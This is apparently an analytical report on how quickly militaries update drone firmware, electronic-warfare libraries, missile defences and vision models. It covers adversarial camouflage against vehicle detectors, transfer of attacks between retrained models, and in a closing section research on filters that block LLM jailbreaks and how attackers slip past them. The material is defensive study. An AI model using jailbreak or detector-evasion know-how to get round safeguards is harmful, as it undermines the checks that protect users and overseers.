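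The group's version of Betaflight from 16 December 2025 warns the pilot when the drone receives a command to switch off its motors. If the pilot did not send the command, a Ukrainian team that can forge the control signal is probably nearby. The group says it has stopped developing TLRS, but the master sergeant thinks Russian units still get it through Telegram.

In *All Russian FPV drones run on domestic firmware*, by the Russian state news agency TASS, a drone technician claims that Ukraine's firmware is weaker. Schwennesen's Ukrainian hosts thought just as highly of their own firmware, and neither side has published a comparison.

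Long-range drones such as the Shahed are updated differently because a few large factories make them. *From Shahed to Geran*, by the American research institute CSIS, describes a cycle in which the Russians try improvised changes in combat, drop those that fail, and standardise the rest for mass production, all within weeks. Most of the known changes involve new parts. Kryzhanivska (2025) reported in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that by December 2025 some Shaheds carried cameras and modems that let an operator choose a target from live video or steer around decoys.

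Many observers believe that Russia adapts more slowly than Ukraine but spreads a successful change more widely. In 2023, Crawford contrasted Ukraine's bottom-up innovation with Russia's top-down system, and Schwennesen inferred a slower Russian cycle from captured equipment and intercepted messages. Dates collected by the Institute for the Study of War give this view some support. Russian forces began using Gerbera drones (cheap relatives of the Shahed) with added cameras in autumn 2024 but did not use them on a large scale until about a year later. Detectors for approaching interceptors also appeared on reconnaissance drones in autumn 2024, and by September 2025 most Supercam drones had them.

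Volunteers wrote Russian drone firmware, crews tested it, and new versions came out every few weeks, much as in Ukraine. Russia may therefore be slow mainly at changes that need a factory. Even these do not always reach everyone, since Russian military bloggers complain of too few fibre-optic drones and signal relays. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that Ukrainian tactical leaders thought Russia had moved slightly ahead in tactical adaptation, which would be surprising if Russia were much slower to adapt.

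### The cost of many local versions

When every workshop makes its own changes, drones of the same model end up different from one another. According to OSW, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military's drone branch, use more than 250 models, which differ in assembly methods, operating procedures and quality standards. Manuti called the number of models and configurations the biggest problem with Ukrainian FPV production. He would choose a few of the best models and standardise their equipment and settings so that workshops could prepare drones faster.

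The variety also makes training harder. A Ukrainian instructor interviewed in C4ISRNET's *Of fiber optics and FPVs* (2025) said that a newcomer needs at least three months to reach beginner level, and that FPV pilots need some engineering skill because they have to repair their own drones. A pilot who moves to another unit may find different firmware, frequencies and ground equipment. The *Unmanned Tech Brief* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that the armed forces have started to standardise some of this, for example with a universal ground station for fibre-optic drones.

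Sources disagree about how many state-supplied drones are unfit for use. In NV's *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says* (2025), Sternenko put the figure at up to 60%. He has a stake in the argument, since his foundation refits such drones. The 3rd Assault Brigade's figure of 50% includes drones that only needed to be matched to local frequencies or ground equipment, and Manuti says that serious factory defects are rare. A large part of the 60% could therefore be sound drones with the wrong radio for their sector.

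Standardising on a single configuration would also make Ukrainian drones easier for the Russians to detect, just as Ukrainian detector crews benefit when Russian factories rarely change their transmitters. The chat-room swaps worked because units differed, so a drone that was useless in one sector could still fly in another. TechRadar suggests shared standards for connectors and frequency bands, which would let a pilot move a transmitter from one drone to another without a full workshop. This would remove differences in plugs and mountings, which mostly hinder repairs, while keeping the variety in frequencies that confuses the enemy.

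### What can be learned from the war so far

The published statistics are too imprecise to show the effect of updates. OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% two years later. It also reports that 60–80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, and that jamming stopped up to 75% of both sides' drones in 2024. If jamming stopped close to 75%, the accuracy figure must leave out most of the drones that never arrived. Total losses don't show the effect of updates either, because Ukraine was flying far more drones in 2024, when it lost at least 10,000 a month to electronic warfare alone, than in 2023, when it lost an estimated five to ten thousand a month in total.

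Better figures presumably exist, but Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that information on weapons' effectiveness is restricted. The public record therefore relies on manufacturers, volunteers who need donations, and units willing to let journalists in, and units whose updates failed have less reason to do so.

Even complete figures would be hard to interpret, because both sides change their equipment at the same time. In 2026 Russia began fitting some Shaheds with jammers to stop Ukrainian interceptor drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses* (2026). In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptors had doubled in four months. The jammers may have failed, too few Shaheds may have carried them, or they may have worked while Ukraine's interceptors improved even faster.

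The most convincing evidence for updates comes from individual crews. Many on both sides have described being unable to fly a drone in their sector, changing its frequency, and then flying the same drone in the same place. The change is very likely the reason the drone could fly again. These accounts are enough to show that updates can restore a jammed drone, but not how long the benefit usually lasts, how many drones it saves, or whether the side that updates faster wins more ground.

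An army could learn more about whether an update works by giving it to half of the crews in a sector and comparing their losses with the other half's over the same weeks. No such comparison is public. A commander who believed that an update worked would be reluctant to withhold it, though some crews often have to wait anyway because of a shortage of parts or programmers.

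## Reprogramming radars, jammers and missile defences

Fighter aircraft, warships and missile-defence batteries face the same contest as FPV drones, but crews cannot rewrite their software in a front-line workshop. These systems cost far more, stay in service for decades and run programs that took years to test. Engineers therefore often keep the information most likely to go out of date in a separate file.

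### The mission data file

A military aircraft carries a receiver that picks up radar signals and measures features such as their frequency and the time between pulses. It compares these measurements with a library of known signals, called the mission data file. If it finds a match, it can warn the pilot which radar is tracking the aircraft, and the jammer can transmit the response listed for that radar. A crew can load a new file without changing the main program, which does the measuring, matching and jamming.

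A receiver with a fixed library cannot match a signal that the library lacks. Rohde & Schwarz, a German electronics company, points out that radars can have hidden modes, with different frequencies, pulse intervals or hopping schemes, that an enemy is very unlikely to use before a real conflict. A library compiled in peacetime will probably lack these modes, so receivers could encounter many unknown signals at once on the first night of a war.

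### The reprogramming cycle

The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, formed in 2021 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, does most of this work in the US Air Force and supports more than 70 systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* describes the usual cycle. Aircraft record signals in flight, and after they land, their units send the recordings to a reprogramming centre. Engineers there look for anything new and decide whether it matters. They then write new entries, test the file and send it out.

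Testing has been a weak point. In 2020 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that the laboratory for F-35 fighters still lacked the equipment to test mission data fully under realistic conditions. The wing has tried a faster wartime process built around a "risk matrix", according to Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*. The matrix helps engineers tell commanders how much risk they would accept by using a file sooner. In terms of the simple model, commanders can then weigh a shorter response time R against a higher chance q of a bad update.

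During the Cold War the cycle could take weeks or months. In September 2023 the wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, said it had been updating F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers every three months. He set a goal of three hours from the moment a pilot detects a new threat, according to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023).

The wing tested itself in early 2024 in an exercise called Rapid Raven. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours* quotes Koslov as saying more than half of its systems were "near or underneath" the deadline. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying "underneath or exceeding", and calculates that at least 35 systems could be updated in time. It is therefore unclear how many met the deadline.

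The exercise also covered less of the cycle than the goal does. It began when the wing received an emergency request for new files, according to Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1*. In a war, the recordings would first have to reach Eglin. Koslov said in 2023 that they could amount to terabytes, and that there was no way to move that much data out of a combat zone that fast. An enemy would also try to jam or destroy the links.

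In 2024 the Navy sent the carrier Abraham Lincoln and a Marine F-35 squadron to the Middle East earlier than planned, and engineers finished the squadron's mission data file in six weeks instead of the usual three months (Naval Aviation News, 2025). Such a file combines new intelligence, fixes and design improvements, so it is a bigger job than an emergency update. Six weeks is therefore a better guide than three hours to how long a complete new F-35 file takes.

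Sending out a finished file can be quick. Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* describes a test in which an E-3 radar aircraft received and processed an update while flying. But somebody still has to load the file. Koslov told reporters about a unit of older fighters that "lost" several aircraft in a Red Flag wargame to a simulated threat missing from their files. Eglin sent a corrected file before the next mission, but the unit did not know the file had arrived, flew without it and lost again. After the crews loaded it, they did not suffer the same losses.

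Old equipment slows the work too. Breaking Defense notes that some systems use decades-old electronics with their own data formats, so engineers have to adapt each update by hand. Secrecy rules add to the delay because staff must use special systems to move data between classification levels.

Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, said in DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024) that three hours was not fast enough, but he declined to set a new target in case people relaxed once they had met it. A year later he said the wing had in some cases halved the time it takes to reprogram waveforms (the signals that jammers transmit), according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). He gave no starting figure, so the current speed is unclear.

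### Patriot and Russia's ballistic missiles

Ukraine's main defence against ballistic missiles is Patriot, an American system that tracks an incoming missile by radar and fires an interceptor at it. In May 2025 a Ukrainian air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said Russia had changed its missiles so that they manoeuvred in flight and carried radar decoys. Patriot's software has to predict where the interceptor should meet the missile, which is harder when the missile turns in flight.

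A US inspector general's report that August, citing the Defense Intelligence Agency, also said that Ukraine had struggled because of these manoeuvres. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes the report's two examples. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June, and shot down or suppressed seven of 13 on 9 July. The second result does not illustrate the difficulty well, because it is well above Ukraine's usual rate.

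According to the most widely repeated figures, which The Moscow Times (2025) cites from the Financial Times, Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russia's ballistic missiles in August 2025 but only 6% in September. RUSI's *Iskander* gives counts from a different dataset over a longer period, covering Russia's Iskander-M missile and, until the end of September, the similar North Korean KN-23.

| Period in 2025 | Launched | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
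|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

By these counts, Ukraine intercepted a larger share in the summer than in the spring, even though Ihnat had already described the modified missiles in May. The autumn drop therefore followed an unusually good summer and returned the rate to roughly its spring level.

Monthly rates also depend heavily on a few nights. Ukraine intercepted 67 missiles between June and September, 52 of them in six engagements, and it intercepted none in 36 of the 50 attacks. Some of those 36 may have hit places that no Patriot was protecting, since Ukraine had only six batteries. The Financial Times figure of 6% for September can fit RUSI's four-month average of 37% only if June and July were better than average. Russia launched fewer missiles in September, so that month's low rate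 has less effect on the average.

RUSI does see a longer decline since about 2024 in places where Ukraine is known to have had Patriots. It considers three explanations for the latest drop:

- Russia may be firing the missiles on a steeper path. They would then arrive faster, and the force available for sharp turns grows with the square of the speed. This would need few software changes or none. One objection is that Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, has hit test targets faster than an Iskander, though the older PAC-2 might have more trouble.
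- Russia may have improved the decoys. This fits reports of a software upgrade better, because a modern decoy needs software to imitate what an interceptor's radar expects to see. RUSI found no direct evidence for it.
- Russia may be overwhelming the defences with many missiles at once. RUSI thinks this unlikely, partly because Ukraine seems to have done better against larger salvos.

Officials are more confident than RUSI about the cause. Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, confirmed on 7 November 2025 that changes to the missiles' trajectory had reduced interceptions. He said Patriot's makers, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, were working with Ukraine on a response (Roaten, *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*). Ukraine was already sending them data from its engagements, but officials admitted the resulting updates often lagged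 behind Russia's changes (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence*, 2025).

More than five months passed between Ihnat's statement and Kremenetskyi's. The makers may have released updates in between but evidently had not solved the problem. If Russia can alter a flight path in weeks and the makers need months to respond, Patriot will be vulnerable most of the time.

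By late 2026 the interception rate was lower still. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions in 83 days, out of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles. This is weak evidence of whether the software updates worked, because Ukraine was running out of interceptors. President Zelenskyy said it was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month, while the estimate implies that Russia was launching about 120. Those deliveries alone would have stopped only 10% of the missiles, even if every interceptor had hit.

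### The US Navy in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. On 19 October the American destroyer Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched from Yemen. The Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics then set up a round-the-clock watch to advise ships, according to Navy Times (2024). After each engagement, crews sent the centre their radar and sensor data with a "storyboard" of what had happened, and specialists ashore analysed the data.

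By February 2024 the centre was using this data to advise ships on tuning their radars, C4ISRNET (2024) reported. A radar set to ignore small, slow objects such as birds could also miss a drone. Officials did not say which settings they had changed. The commander of the air group on the carrier Eisenhower mentioned only new tactics and "some radar optimisation", according to Fabey in *Radar and tactics modifications help USN forces counter Houthi unmanned threats*.

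The Navy used this feedback loop 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). That is about once every eight days, or once for every three of the 170 Houthi attacks on Navy warships in that period. A ship needed about 48 hours after an engagement to send its data. The destroyer Mason alone sent about five terabytes during its deployment, according to USNI News' *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders* (2024).

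Some changes came much faster. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told a conference that the destroyer Stockdale adjusted its radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it sailed into danger, according to Defense One (2025). Cooper and other officials believe these adjustments helped. They may be right, but their accounts do not compare results before and after a change, and the Navy was improving its tactics and training at the same time.

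### What can change quickly

The Navy could adjust a radar within hours partly because a crew can change settings and tactics without a new version of the main program. Fixing Patriot probably requires changing the program itself. If the software predicts a missile's path wrongly or classifies a decoy as a warhead, engineers may have to change calculations that the battery also uses against other targets. They then need to check that the battery can still hit everything it could before, since the change could let through a missile that the old version would have stopped.

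Designers can save time by keeping the parts of a system that depend on the enemy separate from the parts that must stay stable, but they have to plan this separation from the start. When data about enemy systems is kept in a mission data file, for example, engineers can concentrate their tests on the new entries.

A mission data file can add a radar mode only if the receiver can pick up the signal and the main program can measure the features that identify it. Even a small file can be unsafe. The F-35's mission data helps the aircraft tell friend from foe, so one wrong entry could lead a pilot to treat a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

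### Cognitive electronic warfare

Three hours is too long to wait when an unknown radar is already guiding a missile towards a pilot's aircraft. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* reports that Karen Haigh, co-author of a textbook on cognitive electronic warfare, has warned that unfamiliar transmitters can be lethal in less than a minute. With this technology, a system on the aircraft would characterise the unknown signal and choose a response by itself.

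According to Haigh, such a system must assess the situation, decide what to do and learn. If it detects a signal that is not in its library, it first estimates from the pulses what kind of radar is transmitting and whether that radar is searching or tracking. It then picks a jamming signal and checks how the radar responds. If the radar loses its track or changes mode, the jamming may be working, and the system can record this for the next encounter. If nothing changes, it tries something else. This feedback is unreliable, because the radar might have changed mode for another reason, or its crew might be faking the response.

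In the early 2010s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began two programmes to develop systems that could devise a response to unfamiliar signals during a mission and check from the enemy's transmissions whether it had worked. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare was for jamming communications links, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures was for countering radars.

More than a decade later, public evidence suggests that people still do most of this work. Koslov called cognitive electronic warfare more a "buzzword" than a reality in 2023, and in June 2024 he said that boxes which decide and act alone were "still a few years away". Breaking Defense gave two reasons: training advanced models takes more computing power than a pod under a wing can hold, and one aircraft may not receive an unfamiliar signal often enough to analyse it. Even an aircraft with a cognitive system would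 therefore benefit from a central hub that combines recordings from many others.

How close the technology is depends partly on what counts as learning. Haigh counts the Kalman filter, a common algorithm for estimating quantities from noisy measurements, as machine learning, and pointed out that people who say they will never let AI make decisions in the field overlook it. But a Kalman filter that tracks a missile normally updates its estimate by a fixed formula, which makes it more like a drone radio that switches channels by rule than a jammer that works out a new response.

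In December 2024 Fenner was looking for a more modest tool, one that could spot an unfamiliar signal during a mission and send it back at once, so that engineers could start work before the aircraft landed. He had not yet found one. In September 2025 his teams were still picking enemy systems to study, designing waveforms against them and testing the results themselves. Some aircraft may already secretly carry more capable systems.

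## Retraining vision models, and whether old attacks work on new ones

Changing how a vision model responds to tanks usually means training it again, because what it has learned about tanks is spread over millions of numbers. In a mission data file, by contrast, an engineer can find the entry for one radar and correct it.

### The retraining cycle

Retraining starts with video, much of it from drones' own cameras. Engineers choose which frames to keep, because an hour of flight yields tens of thousands of nearly identical pictures of fields. People then label the frames by drawing a box around each object and naming it. During training, a program runs the model on batches of labelled pictures, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this many thousands of times.

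The engineers hold back some labelled pictures and test the finished model on them. If frames from one flight end up in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising a particular row of trees. A fairer test uses flights from later dates and other places, and includes the enemy's newest camouflage.

A model that runs well on a server may be too large for the small computer on a cheap drone. Engineers can shrink it by storing each parameter with fewer digits, deleting parameters that contribute little, or training a small model to imitate the large one. Any of these methods can change the model's answers, so engineers need to test the compressed version again before installing it. Better chips would reduce the need for compression. Janes, a British defence publisher, reports that one project under a 2026 agreement between Britain and Ukraine is developing low-power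 AI chips for unmanned systems.

### Ukraine's training data

Ukraine runs two main platforms where companies can train military models. Avengers Labs holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the military's battle-management system, which keeps adding more. They show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, and aerial targets such as Shaheds. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights.

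Companies need a licence to use Avengers Labs. They must not be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory, and their owners and managers must have no ties to Russia. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026. Up to 12 British companies may train models there, but the data must stay inside the platform, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. The first product Britain expects to deploy will guard a military site against protesters and spies, so not all of this work will improve drones.

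The other platform, Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026 with software from the American company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Its data includes ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day, which developers use mainly to train interceptor drones.

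There is far more raw footage than labelled data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. The 5 million labelled frames in Avengers Labs would last about 56 hours at 25 frames a second.

The only accuracy figure that Ukraine has published for models trained on this data is hard to interpret. The defence ministry said in August 2026 that its detector finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It had reported about 70% in 2025, along with 2.2 seconds to detect an object, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (2026). The ministry may be repeating an old number, or better Russian concealment may have offset improvements in the models. It has not said how often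 the detector reports a target that isn't there. The figure is also for software that analyses video inside DELTA, and a compressed model on a drone would probably do worse.

### What drone vision can do now

The Ukrainian developer whom the Institute for the Study of War cites on the limits of FPV cameras also said in May 2025 that vision locks generally worked on long-range fixed-wing drones. They worked only moderately well on the quadcopters used along the front, the developer said, and had trouble following moving targets.

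The defence ministry now describes two common uses for models trained on Avengers data. In one, the drone visually locks onto a target that an operator has picked. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That phrase does not specify whether a person must approve the strike.

Automation seems to have gone furthest against aerial targets. The ministry says interceptor drones already destroy Shaheds autonomously, and that one developer can automate 95% of an interception. A Shahed in flight is easier to detect than a hidden gun, because it appears against plain sky and cannot be covered with branches. The ministry wants computer vision on every front-line drone as soon as possible, so many evidently still lack it. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that President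 Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

As drones and autonomous weapons rely more on vision models, the enemy has more reason to look for images that the models get wrong. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find one with the same mathematics used to train it. The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

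An attacker without a copy of the model can send it many inputs and observe its outputs, or train a substitute model, use it to build an attack, and hope the attack also works on the real one. Researchers say an attack transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was made for.

Attacks transfer between models because models that learn from similar data tend to learn similar things. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives a simple example, in which two small models learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using different halves of a dataset. They ended up with similar weights, and so with similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) relays a broader explanation, that the weakness comes from the dataset. Pictures contain faint patterns that help to predict the right label but mean nothing to a person. A model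 of almost any design will learn these patterns, which an attacker can then alter.

This may be a problem for Ukraine's shared platforms. If dozens of companies train on the same frames, their drones may share many blind spots even when their brands and software differ. Keeping the frames inside the platform makes it harder for Russia to train good substitute models, but Russia can film its own tanks and try to extract finished models from captured drones.

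Whether an attack transfers to a new model also depends on the attacker's goal. According to the 2020 review, attacks that only need to cause some mistake transfer easily, while attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer rarely do. Making a drone classify a school bus as a tank should therefore be harder to carry over from one model to the next than hiding a tank, which requires only some mistake.

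### How well old attacks work on new models

The cleanest recent test of how many old attacks still work on a retrained model comes from computer security. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a model that helps Gmail recognise file types so that each attachment goes to the right malware scanner. With a copy of the model, they could fool it 90% of the time by changing a few bytes of a file. When they trained the same design again from a different random start, attacks built on one version fooled the other only 35% of the time, even with ten bytes changed.

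Two older studies used images. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) tested six well-known networks that classify photographs. Other researchers had built an attack for each network, and the study tried every attack on all six. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) let an attack probe one group of models until it found images that fooled them, then tried those images on four freshly generated groups. It ran this test on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs.

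| Test | Change of model | Success on the original | Success on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, file types | Same design, new random start | 90% | 35% |
| Sengupta and colleagues, photographs | VGG-16 to its close relative VGG-19 | 78% | 74% |
| Sengupta and colleagues, photographs | VGG-16 to the unrelated GoogLeNet | 78% | 39% |
| Amich and colleagues, digits | New group made from the same base model | 100% | 13% |
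| Amich and colleagues, colour photographs | New group made from the same base model | 100% | 79% |

The figures for Amich and colleagues start at 100% because they count only attacks that had already worked. The last column gives a rough estimate of p, which in the simple model is the chance that a countermeasure still works after an update. If the army updates every 14 days and the enemy needs 14 days to find a new countermeasure, exposure equals p, so the drones would be exposed between 13% and 79% of the time, depending on the row. Drone video is more like colour photographs than handwritten digits, so the higher figures are probably the better guide.

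The simple model also assumes that each update has the same independent chance of defeating a countermeasure. With p at 0.79, only about 31% of countermeasures would survive five updates. But an attack that survives one retraining probably exploits a weakness that comes from the training data, and the next retraining may well leave that weakness in place.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) shows that the rate at which attacks transfer between models can vary widely. Among models that read marks on ballots, the rate was as low as 0.6% for one pair but never zero. However, the paper counts every error on an altered ballot as transfer, so some of that 0.6% may be ordinary misreading.

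A prepared attacker does much better than the table suggests. Nasr and colleagues trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even one extra substitute helped noticeably, and with many, the attack worked nearly as well as one made with a copy of the target. An enemy who did this could have a countermeasure to the next version before the army released it.

In all these tests, the new model learned from much the same data as the old one. An army that knows about a countermeasure can also add correctly labelled examples of it to the training data. Researchers call this adversarial training when an attack algorithm generates the examples. Nasr and colleagues found that it worked against attacks of the size they had trained for, but larger ones succeeded almost every time. It also lowered accuracy on normal files, from 99% to 97% when they trained against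 ten-byte changes and to below 90% when they trained against 15-byte changes.

Protection against one attack may not carry over to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested malware detectors adapted to new data over five successive periods. Training against MalGuise, an attack that modifies malware, gave no protection against a standard gradient-based attack, and training against gradient-based attacks did not reliably help against MalGuise. Adversarial training could also make a captured drone more useful to the enemy, since *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models.

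### Camouflage and decoys

The attacks described so far are digital, meaning the attacker sets the exact pixel values the model receives. An army hiding a tank can't do that. Any pattern it puts on the tank has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light, under mud, and through the poor video of a cheap camera.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used two detectors to design vehicle camouflage, then tested it on detectors not used in the design. Average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell by at least 47.1%. For a physical test, the researchers projected the camouflage onto model vehicles fixed to a whiteboard and photographed them with a smartphone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped.

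Ordinary camouflage also hides things, so a good experiment has to separate its effect from that of the adversarial pattern. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compared optimised patterns of irregular patches with random patterns in the same colours. Against new backgrounds, the optimised patterns reduced average precision by up to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, these were edited images of people, and a model vehicle on a whiteboard also looks very different from a muddy tank seen from a moving drone. At several hundred metres, a tank may cover only a few dozen pixels, too few to show a fine pattern.

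Drone makers may need to worry more about simple methods of attack than about computed patterns. Nasr and colleagues point out that real attackers have very rarely used gradient methods to harm a working system, because something easier usually works. For a tank crew, the easier options are nets, branches, smoke and decoys.

A net that covers a tank's outline removes information that every model needs, so retraining on the old pictures will hardly help. Retraining on pictures of netted tanks might help if some of the outline still shows. A decoy that looks exactly like a tank to the camera will fool any model that relies only on that camera, however often the army retrains it. The army would need another source of information, such as a thermal camera that shows whether the engine is warm.

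The side with the vision model has one advantage, which is that engineers can copy a finished model to thousands of drones, while the enemy has to repaint or cover its vehicles one at a time. If a special pattern stops working, L (the enemy's time to bring a replacement to the front) could be weeks or months. L is much shorter if the replacement is a net that any crew can throw over a vehicle.

### Rotating and regenerating models

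If attacks on one model don't always work on others, a defender can keep several models and switch between them. MTDeep chooses a network at random for each image. Sengupta and colleagues treated the choice as a game in which the attacker learns how often the defender uses each network but not which one will handle the next image. The defender sets the probability of using each network to get the best result against the attacker's best response.

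The gains were modest. On handwritten digits, the attacks fooled single networks between 88% and 98% of the time. Choosing among three networks with equal odds reduced this to 76%, and the calculated mix reduced it to 70%. On photographs, the mix classified 42% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 20% for most single networks. The gains were limited mainly because attacks that fooled one network tended to fool the others, even though their designs differed.

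The paper also reports that when the digit networks had already been through adversarial training, the mix failed on 24% of attacked images and the best single network on 20%. Switching did not help there, which is odd because a defender who calculates the odds correctly can always put all the weight on the best network.

*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) pointed out that an attacker who knows every model in a small set of three to six can look for one image that fools them all. The paper's system, fMTD, generates new models on each device, runs several on every image, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of attack.

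Amich and colleagues went further with Morphence-2.0, which discards its models after limited use. It makes ten copies of a base model, with small random changes to their parameters. It retrains each copy on differently transformed pictures and gives some of them adversarial training as well. A separate detector sends suspicious images to the adversarially trained copies and the rest to the others. After 1,000 images, the system replaces all ten copies with a new set prepared in advance.

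Under a strong attack on colour photographs, a fixed model with adversarial training was only 1.3% accurate, while Morphence-2.0 was about 45% accurate. At one of its two settings, Morphence-2.0 also lost almost no accuracy on normal images, whereas adversarial training of a single model lowered it by 8 percentage points. But in three of the four attacks in the main test, the attacker worked from the base model, so the results mostly measure how well attacks transfer from that model to the different ones the defence uses. A serious attacker could use the published procedure to generate many sets of models and search for images that fool all of them. The experiments on Magika suggest that this would recover much of the lost success.

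Later work assumes that the attacker knows more. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024), the attacker holds every earlier version of the model and uses them all to attack the next, much like an army that has been collecting crashed drones. The defence adds hidden data to the training of each version, chosen so that attacks on earlier versions transfer poorly. The method assumes that the owner can tell when a version has leaked. An army usually knows that it has lost a drone, but not whether the enemy has extracted the model. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses a regularly renewed pool of models, much like Morphence's, to detect false readings in power grids.

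Nasr and colleagues tried simpler changes before settling on a defence. Hiding which parts of a file the model reads made attacks much harder to transfer, but when they trained up to 4,096 substitute models, each with a different guess about the hidden parts, attacks again transferred more than 90% of the time. They then scrambled the input with one round of an encryption method and a secret key, and trained the model on the scrambled files. An attacker with 512 substitute models then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since added this defence to Gmail.

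This defence may not suit drones. The researchers doubt that it will work as well on harder tasks, and scrambling a picture destroys the shapes that a vision model relies on. Gmail's key stays on Google's servers, while a drone would carry its key over enemy territory. Any drone that carries a pool of models has the same problem, since one capture could expose them all. Putting a different model on each batch of drones would be safer, but the army would have to test each model.

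### Rapid patching of language models

Companies that run large language models face a similar contest. Users keep inventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies should get good at blocking new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, instead of trying to build a model that resists every one.

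Their best method retrains a small filter model that checks prompts before the main model answers. Another language model writes up to 1,000 variations on an observed jailbreak, and the filter learns to block them along with the original. After the filter had trained on one example of each of six techniques, attacks using the same techniques succeeded 99.6% less often. Modified versions of the techniques, which the filter had not seen, succeeded 93.6% less often. Without the variations, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the filter trained on all 1,000. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

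The researchers had written the modified attacks in advance, so the test did not include attackers who study the new filter and look for a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew the method might do that.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) followed attacks over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts collected from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In a stricter test that allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts, weekly retraining reduced the share missed from 4% to 0.3%. The filter labelled its own new training data, which worked as well as having people label everything.

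The filter worked because most new jailbreaks were small changes to old ones. Wholly new kinds got through, and a filter that misses an attack will also label it harmless and learn from that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a slower check that combines a suspected jailbreak with known harmful questions and tests whether the main model answers them. They assumed that attackers did not know about the filter.

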